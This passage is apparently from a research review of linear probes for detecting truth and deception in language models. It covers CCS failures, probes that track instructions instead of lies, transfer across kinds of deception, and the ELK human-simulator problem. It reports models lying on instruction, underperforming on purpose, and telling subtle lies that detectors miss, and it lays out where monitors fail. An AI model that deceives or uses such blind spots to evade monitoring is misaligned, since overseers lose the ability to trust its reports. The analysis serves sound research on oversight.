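*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probe then answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal, whether or not that is correct. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always zero, so its penalty is zero, the lowest possible.

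Their other theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to them. The quantity p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 only changes sign, so its square stays the same. The second term can change, but Farquhar and colleagues treat this as an unmotivated bias in the original formula and use a symmetrical version that this replacement doesn't affect. So for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same penalty.

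The theorems do not show that a linear probe can compute each of these alternatives, or that fitting a probe would find them. A linear probe can follow a property only if the activations contain a suitable direction. The more features a network stores as directions, the more alternatives to truth a probe could follow. The assumption that networks store features as directions therefore helps with the format condition but can make it harder to identify which direction represents truth.

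In experiments, fitting found some of the alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla-70B, a 2022 language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, after the answer. They ran CCS 50 times with different random starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and a substantial number of the probes predicted the added word perfectly.

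Both texts in a pair contain the same word, so a linear probe for "Banana" alone could not separate them. The probes must have used a direction for a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". This is the same kind of product that made "black" hard to read linearly in Othello-GPT.

Nobody would add such words to real data, so another experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the text matched. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half predicted her wrong answer on new texts about companies, and the rest mostly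 gave the right one.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes knowledge is the most salient difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Burns and colleagues' results suggest that salience accounts for most of the method's accuracy. When they took the direction along which the paired activations differed most, with no consistency requirement, they got 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

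More consistency requirements would rule out some rivals, but probably not enough. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of "true and commonly believed". Its opposite is "false or not commonly believed", and the two probabilities always add to 1. Farquhar and colleagues add that models can simulate other people's beliefs. A person's beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still wrong, so a feature that represents them could pass every test of coherence. Collin Burns had hoped that there would be few such features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

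### Labels that fit several properties

Labels would quickly rule out "Banana", but not some less obvious alternatives. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers.

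| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on a new subject | 81.0–82.6% | 72.2–76.6% |
| Negated statements, after fitting on affirmative ones only | 37.3–40.8% | 43.1–55.5% |
| Negated statements, after adding negated ones on the other subject | 52.6–60.1% | 56.7–62.9% |

A model that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 shows how accuracy can fall below chance. It writes the activation for a statement as

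h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G represents truth in general, while t_P represents truth in a way that reverses under negation. On affirmative statements p is always 1, so the data contain only the sum t_G + t_P.

Suppose that μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2).

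| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (1, 2) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Both probes classify every affirmative statement correctly, but w = (1, 2) gets every negated statement wrong. In this model, negated examples would be enough to choose between the probes. Adding negated examples helped Levinstein and Herrmann only a little, perhaps because the 550 negated statements about companies made up about 3% of the training examples in that case. Their probes were also small neural networks rather than linear probes, so they had more ways to fit the same labels.

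Better data would deal with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that some rivals to truth will always remain. People can label only statements they are sure about, and most of these are also easy to verify, widely accepted or printed in textbooks. A probe for any of those properties would do well on such data. If a few labels are wrong because the labellers share a mistaken belief, a probe for "commonly believed" could even do better than a probe for truth.

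Researchers can test whether a truth probe is tracking a specific property other than truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a truth probe with a probe that separates statements people believed in a past era from statements that were false according to their beliefs. The two directions were almost at right angles, so this truth probe was not simply measuring what people once believed. According to the paper, the probe may still track how coherent or likely a statement is.

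### Perfect aliasing

In the earlier example of a model that tells a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival, two properties always coincide on part of the data.

| Trial | True bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally rows, the true bit and the called-for answer are always the same, so fitting a probe for one is the same calculation as fitting a probe for the other. Dylan Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

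With the same labels, such a probe may behave differently on rival trials depending on the scale on which the model stores each property. Suppose an activation stores the true bit as 0 or 1 and the called-for answer as 0 or 3. The ally trials are then (0, 0) and (1, 3), and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives a direction along (1, 3). On rival trials, a true bit of 1 appears as (1, 0) and scores 1, while a true bit of 0 appears as (0, 3) and scores 9, so the probe ranks them in the wrong order. If we swap the two scales and train the probe again, it ranks them correctly.

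Both outcomes occurred. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on rival trials, at each model's final layer.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
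| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

The two models in the middle of the table that lied about half the time had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. Their ally-fitted probes tracked the truth fairly well.

The last column shows that the truth was still readable where the ally-fitted probes scored near zero. The probes in that column can't have computed the bit from the called-for answer and the listener's role, because the bit depends on the two in combination, like "black" in Othello. So the activations must have contained something more directly related to the bit.

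In the models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, the ally-fitted probes that ranked rival trials backwards at the final layer ranked them perfectly at earlier layers. This may be because later layers store the coming answer on a larger scale, but nobody has shown that. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues similarly trained models to make errors in some contexts and fitted probes on truthful examples. Probes at middle layers usually still gave the right answer on untruthful examples. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the ambiguity by choosing an earlier layer, but can't check which layers are early enough without labelled lies.

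To check whether the probes were only picking up a copy of the bit from the prompt, Jayabahu had the model infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the model had computed something, but the test covers only models told to deceive, because three attempts to train a model by reward to lie about an inferred bit failed.

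A probe may also read a bit that the model doesn't believe or use. Jayabahu added the direction fitted on both kinds of trial to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. This result provides no evidence that the model uses the bit. The model may still use it, because a good probe can point in a very different direction from the vector that stores its feature.

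### Refitted and frozen probes

A similar ambiguity arises when researchers compare conditions. If a probe fitted under one prompt scores well and another fitted under a second prompt scores badly, the difference could come from the model's activations or from the probes. Using a frozen probe, which is fitted once and then applied in every condition, helps to separate these explanations.

Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, gave them to the same Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted a probe on ally trials under one of them. Without refitting, this probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The two probes mentioned earlier, which agreed on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, were a refitted probe and this original one. Someone who looked only at the refitted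 probes might have concluded that changing the wording made the model conceal the truth.

The model's behaviour did not explain the spread in probe scores. Under two of the versions, it lied to rivals at nearly the same rate (80.3% and 80.5% of trials), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Frozen probes also have a weakness, because the representation may have changed. Jayabahu took a probe fitted on both kinds of trial with a stated bit and applied it to the reward-trained Gemma when the bit had to be inferred. The probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. That model lied on only 23.5% of those rival trials, so both the task and the model's behaviour differed in this comparison. Using both frozen and refitted probes at least shows whether the choice between them affects the result.

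### Truth under deceptive instructions

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) studied more varied statements. Models labeled each statement "True" or "False" under a prompt that called for honesty, deception or neither. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B, by contrast, still gave the correct answer 92% of the time when told to deceive.

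Linear probes could predict the instructed answer from the models' activations under all three prompts, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues infer that the models preserve the factual signal and that later layers reverse the answer. This may be right, but the probes don't establish it. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other if its sign is reversed. An accurate probe could therefore be detecting either the truth or the answer the model is about to give.

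They also fitted a separate probe for each prompt, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show that the same direction works for all three prompts. The frozen-probe test would be more informative. Under the deceptive prompt, a probe fitted under the honest prompt should still rank true statements above false ones if it tracks truth, but should reverse that order if it tracks the answer the model is about to give.

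Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the average strength of each feature under different prompts. In Llama, the averages for the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those for the honest and neutral prompts kept a cosine similarity above 0.95. A few features were active almost only under one kind of instruction.

These shifts are good evidence that the model represents the instruction, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. Suppose half of the statements are true, and a feature is active on true statements under the honest prompt and on false ones under the deceptive prompt. Its average activation is the same under both prompts, even though the feature has flipped completely. A change in the average is more likely to reflect the deceptive prompt itself, which called the model "dishonest" and told it to judge statements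 "incorrectly".

### Cases that would settle it

To identify a truth probe, a developer needs labelled cases in which truth differs from its rivals.

| Rival to truth | Where the two differ | Who can label these cases |
|---|---|---|
| What people believe | Misconceptions and undetected errors | Someone who knows better |
| What the task calls for | Instructed lies and games with rivals | Whoever set the task |
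| What the model says | Lies and slips | Someone who knows the truth |

Separating truth from one rival at a time may not be enough, because a probe can mix all four properties. Suppose a probe adds them with equal weights, counting +1 for yes and −1 for no, and classifies a statement as true if the total is positive. A true statement that lacks only one rival property gets 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and a false statement that has only one rival property gets −2, so the probe classifies both correctly and passes all three tests. But a false statement that people believe, that the task calls for and that the model asserts also gets 2, so the probe classifies it as true.

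Successful deception produces this kind of statement. It is also the hardest kind to label, because a labeller whom the model has fooled will mark it as true. Fitting a probe to such labels would then penalise one that tracked the truth and favour a "human simulator", a probe that outputs what a person would believe. In controlled cases, researchers can avoid this by withholding a fact from the labeller and checking the label themselves. This would help to separate truth from the beliefs of someone who knows less than the researchers, but not from the researchers' own beliefs.

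Labels for lying have a similar problem when they come from instructions. Let d_H be the rate at which a model lies when told to be honest, and d_D the rate when told to deceive, on trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. With equal numbers of each, Jayabahu shows that the labels "was told to deceive" and "lied" agree at a rate of

γ = ½[(1 − d_H) + d_D].

The more reliably a model follows instructions, the harder it is to tell whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction to lie. In one version of the game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under one instruction and 68.8% under the other, so the labels for lying and for the instruction agreed on about 78.5% of trials. A Gemma-2-9B model obeyed both instructions perfectly, so this share, γ, was 1 and no number of trials could distinguish the two labels. A researcher who wants an expected 25 disagreements needs 25/(1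 − γ) trials, which is 500 when γ is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99.

When a model deceives without being told to, there is no instruction to use as a label. Jayabahu points out that fitting on both kinds of trial requires labelled deceptive examples, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model deceiving. The developer would first have to catch the model lying by some other means, and then hope that its later lies resembled the labelled ones.

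## How well deception probes carry over to new cases

A developer who has caught a model lying in a few ways can fit a probe on those lies, but needs it to detect other kinds too. It would do so if the model stored all its deception along one direction and the labelled lies were enough to find that direction. Researchers usually test for this by fitting a probe on one kind of deception and scoring it on another, which they call transfer.

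### High scores and false alarms

The best-known positive result comes from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), in which linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999. The researchers used two kinds of training data: instructions to be honest paired with instructions to be deceptive, and responses to short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on a chatbot playing a dishonest car salesman, a trading bot that hides its use of insider tips, and an agent that pretends to have forgotten dangerous knowledge.

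Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat. They call probes promising for future monitoring but "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

The false alarms alone would justify this caution. In the earlier example of 100 deceptive responses in a million, a probe that catches 95% of them also flags about 10,000 responses that aren't deceptive. Catching 99% would find only four more deceptive responses, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms. The probe could still be useful as a first filter, since deception is about 94 times as common among the flagged responses as among all responses. A second check could then examine the flagged responses, though it would help little if it made the same mistakes.

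The 1% rate also comes from chat unrelated to deception. Because the probe sometimes reacts to the topic of deception, it could flag a much larger share of honest responses in settings where people often discuss lying.

### From one kind of lie to another

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 responses from four open-weight models. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes fitted on honest and deceptive instructions did little better than guessing on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

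*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested further probes on four of the datasets, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROC for a logistic regression probe fitted on other data, at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the network. The last column gives AUROC at the earlier layer for a probe fitted on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Fitted elsewhere, 20% | Fitted elsewhere, 66% | Fitted on the same dataset |
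|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Denying that it knows hazardous answers | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

The activations contain information that separates most of these lies from honest answers, but the probe fitted on other data didn't detect it. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes in the last column use activations taken after a follow-up question asking whether the previous response was deceptive. Those probes could also have learned quirks of each dataset.

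*Beyond Liars' Bench* interprets the very low scores in the last row as a sign that the model represents false denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. There is a simpler explanation, which is that the probe reacts to the words of a denial. In the version of this dataset for Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. The AUROC of a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts is

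½(1 + share of lies flagged − share of honest answers flagged).

Flagging every denial therefore scores ½(1 + 0.899 − 0.068) ≈ 0.916 without reading any activations, and flagging everything except denials scores about 0.08. A probe that happened to give "I do not know" a low score would seem to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

The choice of layer can reverse the result. Al Zami and colleagues fitted a probe to this model by the same method at two layers, and it scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. At layer 40, the lies mostly scored above the honest answers in the same dataset, but all 139 fell below the threshold set on ordinary answers, so the probe caught none of them.

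In a stricter test, Al Zami and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any of the four models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report much higher rates, from 95% to 99%, perhaps partly because honest answers given under pressure look more like lies than ordinary chat does.

### Testing for a single direction

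In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) investigated why probes fail, using Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The study used three datasets: false answers to factual questions, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own estimated belief. On the first dataset, linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

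Kumar wrote down each hypothesis's predictions in advance. If deception is one direction, a probe fitted on any of the datasets should score at least 0.90 on the others, and a probe that can use several directions should do no better than a probe with one. If deception occupies a subspace with several directions, the probe that can use several should do clearly better, and several directions should stand out from chance in the data.

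Kumar compared probes of different sizes by restricting each to the first k principal components of the activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all earlier ones. The table gives each probe's AUROC on false answers.

| k | Lowest of the four models | Highest of the four models |
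|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The first row shows only that deception isn't the direction of greatest variation, although Kumar takes it as a decisive rejection of the single-direction hypothesis. The earlier probe example has the same pattern. Its honest activations were (0, 1) and (4, 1), and its deceptive ones were (1, 2) and (5, 2). The first principal component is roughly (1, 0.06), because the first entry varies most, and a probe restricted to it has an AUROC of 0.75. With both components, logistic regression can find (0, 1), which is still a single direction and has an AUROC of 1. Likewise, Kumar's full linear probes each score activations along one direction, so one direction was enough to reach 0.998 within that dataset.

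The search for directions that stand out from chance is also inconclusive. Kumar took the difference between the activations in each pair of honest and deceptive responses, found the principal components of these differences, and compared them with the components found after randomly reversing signs. No component stood out in any of the models. But principal components depend on products of a difference's entries, which stay the same when every entry changes sign. If each reversal applied to a whole difference, the reversed data would have had nearly the same components as the original, so the test could hardly have detected even a clear direction for deception.

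The transfer test is better evidence. This table gives the results for the largest model.

| Fitted on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

No probe reached 0.90 on a dataset other than its own at any model size, though the role-play probe on the 4B model came close, with 0.874 and 0.854. Fitting a probe on one of these datasets evidently doesn't find a direction for deception in general. Such a direction could still exist, because each probe may have relied on cues specific to its training data.

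One likely cue is the instruction to lie in the prompt. Of the supposedly deceptive responses to factual questions, 29% to 41% still contained the correct answer, even though the model had been told to lie. A probe that detected lies should have done worse on these responses. On the 4B model, the probe scored 0.999 on them and 0.998 on the actual lies, so it seems to detect the instruction to lie.

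Kumar then told the models to answer in different styles, such as like a pirate or a five-year-old. Across eight styles, the probes' average AUROC fell to between 0.485 and 0.759, and was lowest for the largest model. When new probes were trained on plain answers and four of the styles, the average on the other four styles rose back to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that probes are fragile because their training data are narrow.

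This conclusion is plausible, but Kumar also changed the layer from 27 to 34 between the two experiments on the 27B model, and that change contributed to the recovery.

| Probe for the 27B model | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Fitted on plain answers, layer 27 | 0.485 |
| Fitted on plain answers, layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Fitted on plain answers and four styles, layer 34 | 0.983 |

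Most of the improvement came with the change of layer. The deceptive prompt in every style also began by telling the model to "Deliberately give a false answer", so the improved probe may still be detecting that instruction. The experiment shows that a probe can learn to ignore style, but not that it can recognise a new kind of deception.

### Matching the probe to the lie

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* varies the instructions used to fit a probe. It uses a general pair of honest and deceptive prompts, as well as pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. The paper tests the probes on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B.

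| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on a validation set | 0.721 |
| The best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The general probe did very well when the model was told to convince the user of something false (0.984). It did badly on the honesty benchmark MASK, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew (0.374), and barely beat guessing when the model deliberately underperformed on tests (0.518). The best specialised probes raised these two scores to 0.697 and 0.657, which is still poor. Probes fitted directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

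The figure of 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's labels. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching a probe to a kind of lie therefore does help, though less reliably than the average suggests.

The 16 kinds of deception are also less distinct than their names imply. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were strongly correlated with one another (0.84 to 0.97). On artificial test sets made for each kind, the matching probe was among the best three for only 8 of the 16. According to the paper, the specialised probes may partly share a general signal of deceptive intent.

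An example from MASK suggests why the general probe fails under pressure. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The general probe classified a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that it may classify truthful answers this way when the role calls for a lie.

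*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests probes on questions where the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on Llama 3.3 70B, so they tended to rate the wrong answers as more honest than the correct ones. The exception scored 0.956 here but ranked answers backwards in other tests.

The researchers then fitted a new probe on simple facts and on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the formatting test, which is unsurprising after that training. Its score on personas absent from its training data, such as a flat-earther, is more impressive. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, it scored 0.976, while the earlier probes scored between 0.325 and 0.901. However, this probe detects answers that contradict what the model says by default,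 so it would also flag an actor's false lines even when nobody believes them.

### Finding the part that transfers

Even when a probe transfers badly, its training data may have contained the right information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted probes on role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. They took the 100 strongest principal components of the role-play activations and built a small subset by repeatedly adding the component that most improved the score on labelled examples from the new setting. They still fitted the probe's weights only on role-play.

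| Components available to the probe | Insider trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (ordinary probe) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| All 100, with weights fitted on the new setting | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-play data therefore contained nearly all the information the probe needed for these two settings, but ordinary fitting didn't isolate it. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all of them. On a third test, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

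Yoo and Skapars chose components without labels from the new setting. They had a language model read the role-play examples at each end of a component, describe the difference, and rate how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. This closed 78% of the gap for insider trading, but only 25% for underperformance.

The results don't show that one direction works in every setting. Only five components were selected for more than one of the three tests. Yoo and Skapars measured the scores on held-out examples, but they selected components using labels from the new setting, so the selected components may reflect cues specific to that setting. The study covers one small model and one source of training data.

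### Several representations or narrow training data

These failures have two main explanations. The model could represent several kinds of deception separately, or it could have a single representation of deception that probes miss because their training data are too narrow.

| Test | Several representations | One representation, narrow data |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on one kind of deception, test on another | Fails | Often fails |
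| Fit and test on the same kind | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fit on several kinds, test on a new one | Fails, unless it resembles one of them | Improves as the training data vary more |
| Remove misleading cues from a narrow probe | Helps little with other kinds | Helps a lot with other kinds |

Most published results concern the first two rows, where the predictions are nearly the same. The last two are more informative.

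For the third row, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes fitted on one dataset with Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.732 on the other five. When they fitted a probe on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, the average rose to 0.850, or to 0.915 without the dataset of hazardous questions, where wording matters so much. This supports the explanation based on narrow data. However, *Beyond Liars' Bench* found that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best choice. Each setup used 1,000 examples from that collection, so the mixture would have had fewer of each kind.

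Whether a single direction is enough may depend on the model. Of the persona directions described earlier, the one that Al Zami and colleagues built from all their deceptive and honest characters had an average AUROC over each model's datasets of 0.899 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.762 on Mistral, but only 0.441 on Qwen2.5-72B. Getting Qwen to stay in character more often didn't solve the problem.

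More data doesn't always add useful variety. When Al Zami and colleagues increased the number of role-play questions from 30 to 150, with many new topics and formats, the Llama average fell to 0.881. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports better results from adding questions that separate truth from obedience, perhaps because they target a known weakness.

*Rift* (2026) makes a stronger case for a shared representation. A probe fitted only on English lies had a perfect average score in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and probes also transferred between model families and between role-play and a bluffing game. But a check on whether response length explained the transfer between families gave mixed results. In the bluffing game, the model was also told to make the user believe something false, so these results are mainly evidence about instructed lies.

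The two explanations may both be partly right. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have general directions for truth as well as directions specific to one domain, and that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. Suppose an instructed lie changes the first and second entries of an activation, while a lie under pressure changes the first and third. A probe on the first entry would catch both, but a probe trained only on instructed lies might rely mostly on the second and miss the lie under pressure. Current evidence suggests that narrow training data explain many of the failures, since changing the training data has fixed several of them. It is still unknown whether any shared component extends to every kind of deception, and deliberate underperformance remains hard to detect without labels.

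### Lies that nobody requested

In nearly all the test cases, researchers told a model to lie, gave it a role that called for lying, trained it to lie, or wrote a scenario in which lying was tempting. A probe could do well on most of them by detecting the instruction, the role or the scenario rather than the lie.

Models trained to lie can't simply be substituted for models that lie spontaneously. Cooney and colleagues (*Did you lie?*, 2026) provide evidence that some trained models may not hold the beliefs their lies are supposed to contradict. Such a model may not be lying, so a probe that doesn't flag it may be right. They also found labelling errors in tests that pressure models with harmful requests.

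*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) includes lies that models told without any added instruction. Its detector flagged only 9% of these lies from an 8B model and 2% from a 70B model. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. But subtle lies are also the kind that would help a model avoid being caught.

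## Why the work on eliciting latent knowledge did not assume readable representations

Probes are least reliable on lies that differ from the labelled examples, and people can label only the lies they recognise. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) took up this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they asked how developers can train a model to report what it knows when they can't check its answers. They chose not to assume that capable models store their knowledge in a form people can read, and their reasons matter to anyone building a deception detector on that assumption.

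### The vault and the diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery while people watch through a camera. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes recent video and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

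Some of these actions may be too complicated for people to follow. One sequence of actions might stop a robber, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. Extra cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

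A predictor that correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond must have taken the tampering into account somewhere. Its information about the tampering is latent knowledge, meaning knowledge hidden from the person asking. To elicit it, developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal computations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

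Christiano and colleagues prefer questions about the vault to questions about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. If the reporter's answer is that the video doesn't show what is happening, people can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works or whether it was intentional. Such a detector wouldn't need to find a state of intent, but it would catch only deception about things people think to ask about.

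### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, in the hope that it will still answer correctly on harder ones. A weak AI could run the vault during training, so that any tampering is clumsy and people can label every answer with confidence. The harder cases would come when a stronger AI runs the vault.

Christiano and colleagues test this plan on an imagined case in which the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. Their variables differ, however. People might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

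- The direct translator computes the human variables from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports where it is.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
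| The robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| The robber takes it behind a perfect picture | No | No | Yes |

Only the first two cases can be in the training data, because a person watching the video would label the third wrongly. Both reporters fit the labels perfectly, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside mistaken labels, which favour the human simulator, because the ambiguity would remain even if every label were correct. A truth probe fitted without labels could also track what a person would believe instead of what is true.

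"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also acknowledges that it can't say precisely which functions a direct translator should use, or why such functions should exist. The natural latents theorem later gave one set of conditions under which these functions exist.

### Designing for the worst case

Christiano had explained his approach in an earlier post, *My research methodology*. Most techniques for stopping an AI from strategically deceiving its developers depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. He wanted a method that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. He therefore alternated between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it fails, and he ruled out a method if he found even one.

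Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that the method might produce from it. The builder can object that this scenario is inconsistent or implausible, but can't dismiss it just because the predictor is unlikely. To win, the breaker needs a clear failure, in which the model understands the question but gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing that it is wrong.

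In this game, the builder can't assume that networks store features as directions or use human concepts. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that these hypotheses are false. They think language models may mostly use human concepts, but that some of the models' thinking may be alien, have no short explanation, and become harder to understand as models improve. They consider optimistic accounts plausible but worry that these may be "lacking in imagination".

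The approach does allow assumptions. When every method seems to fail, Christiano checks whether the failure stories conflict with what we know about the world. If they do, he may add an explicit assumption that excludes them. In one of his stories, a network predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom. He realised that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a network could still describe parts of the world in much lower-level terms than ours, so a weaker version of the story remained possible.

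Some readers object that the networks in these stories are far simpler than real ones. Christiano replies in *My research methodology* that a bigger and messier network is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. A deception detector depends on one particular part, so finding readable features elsewhere in the network is only mildly reassuring. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis has the same limitation, because it claims only that some features are linear, and these may not include the ones a detector needs.

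### When the concepts do not line up

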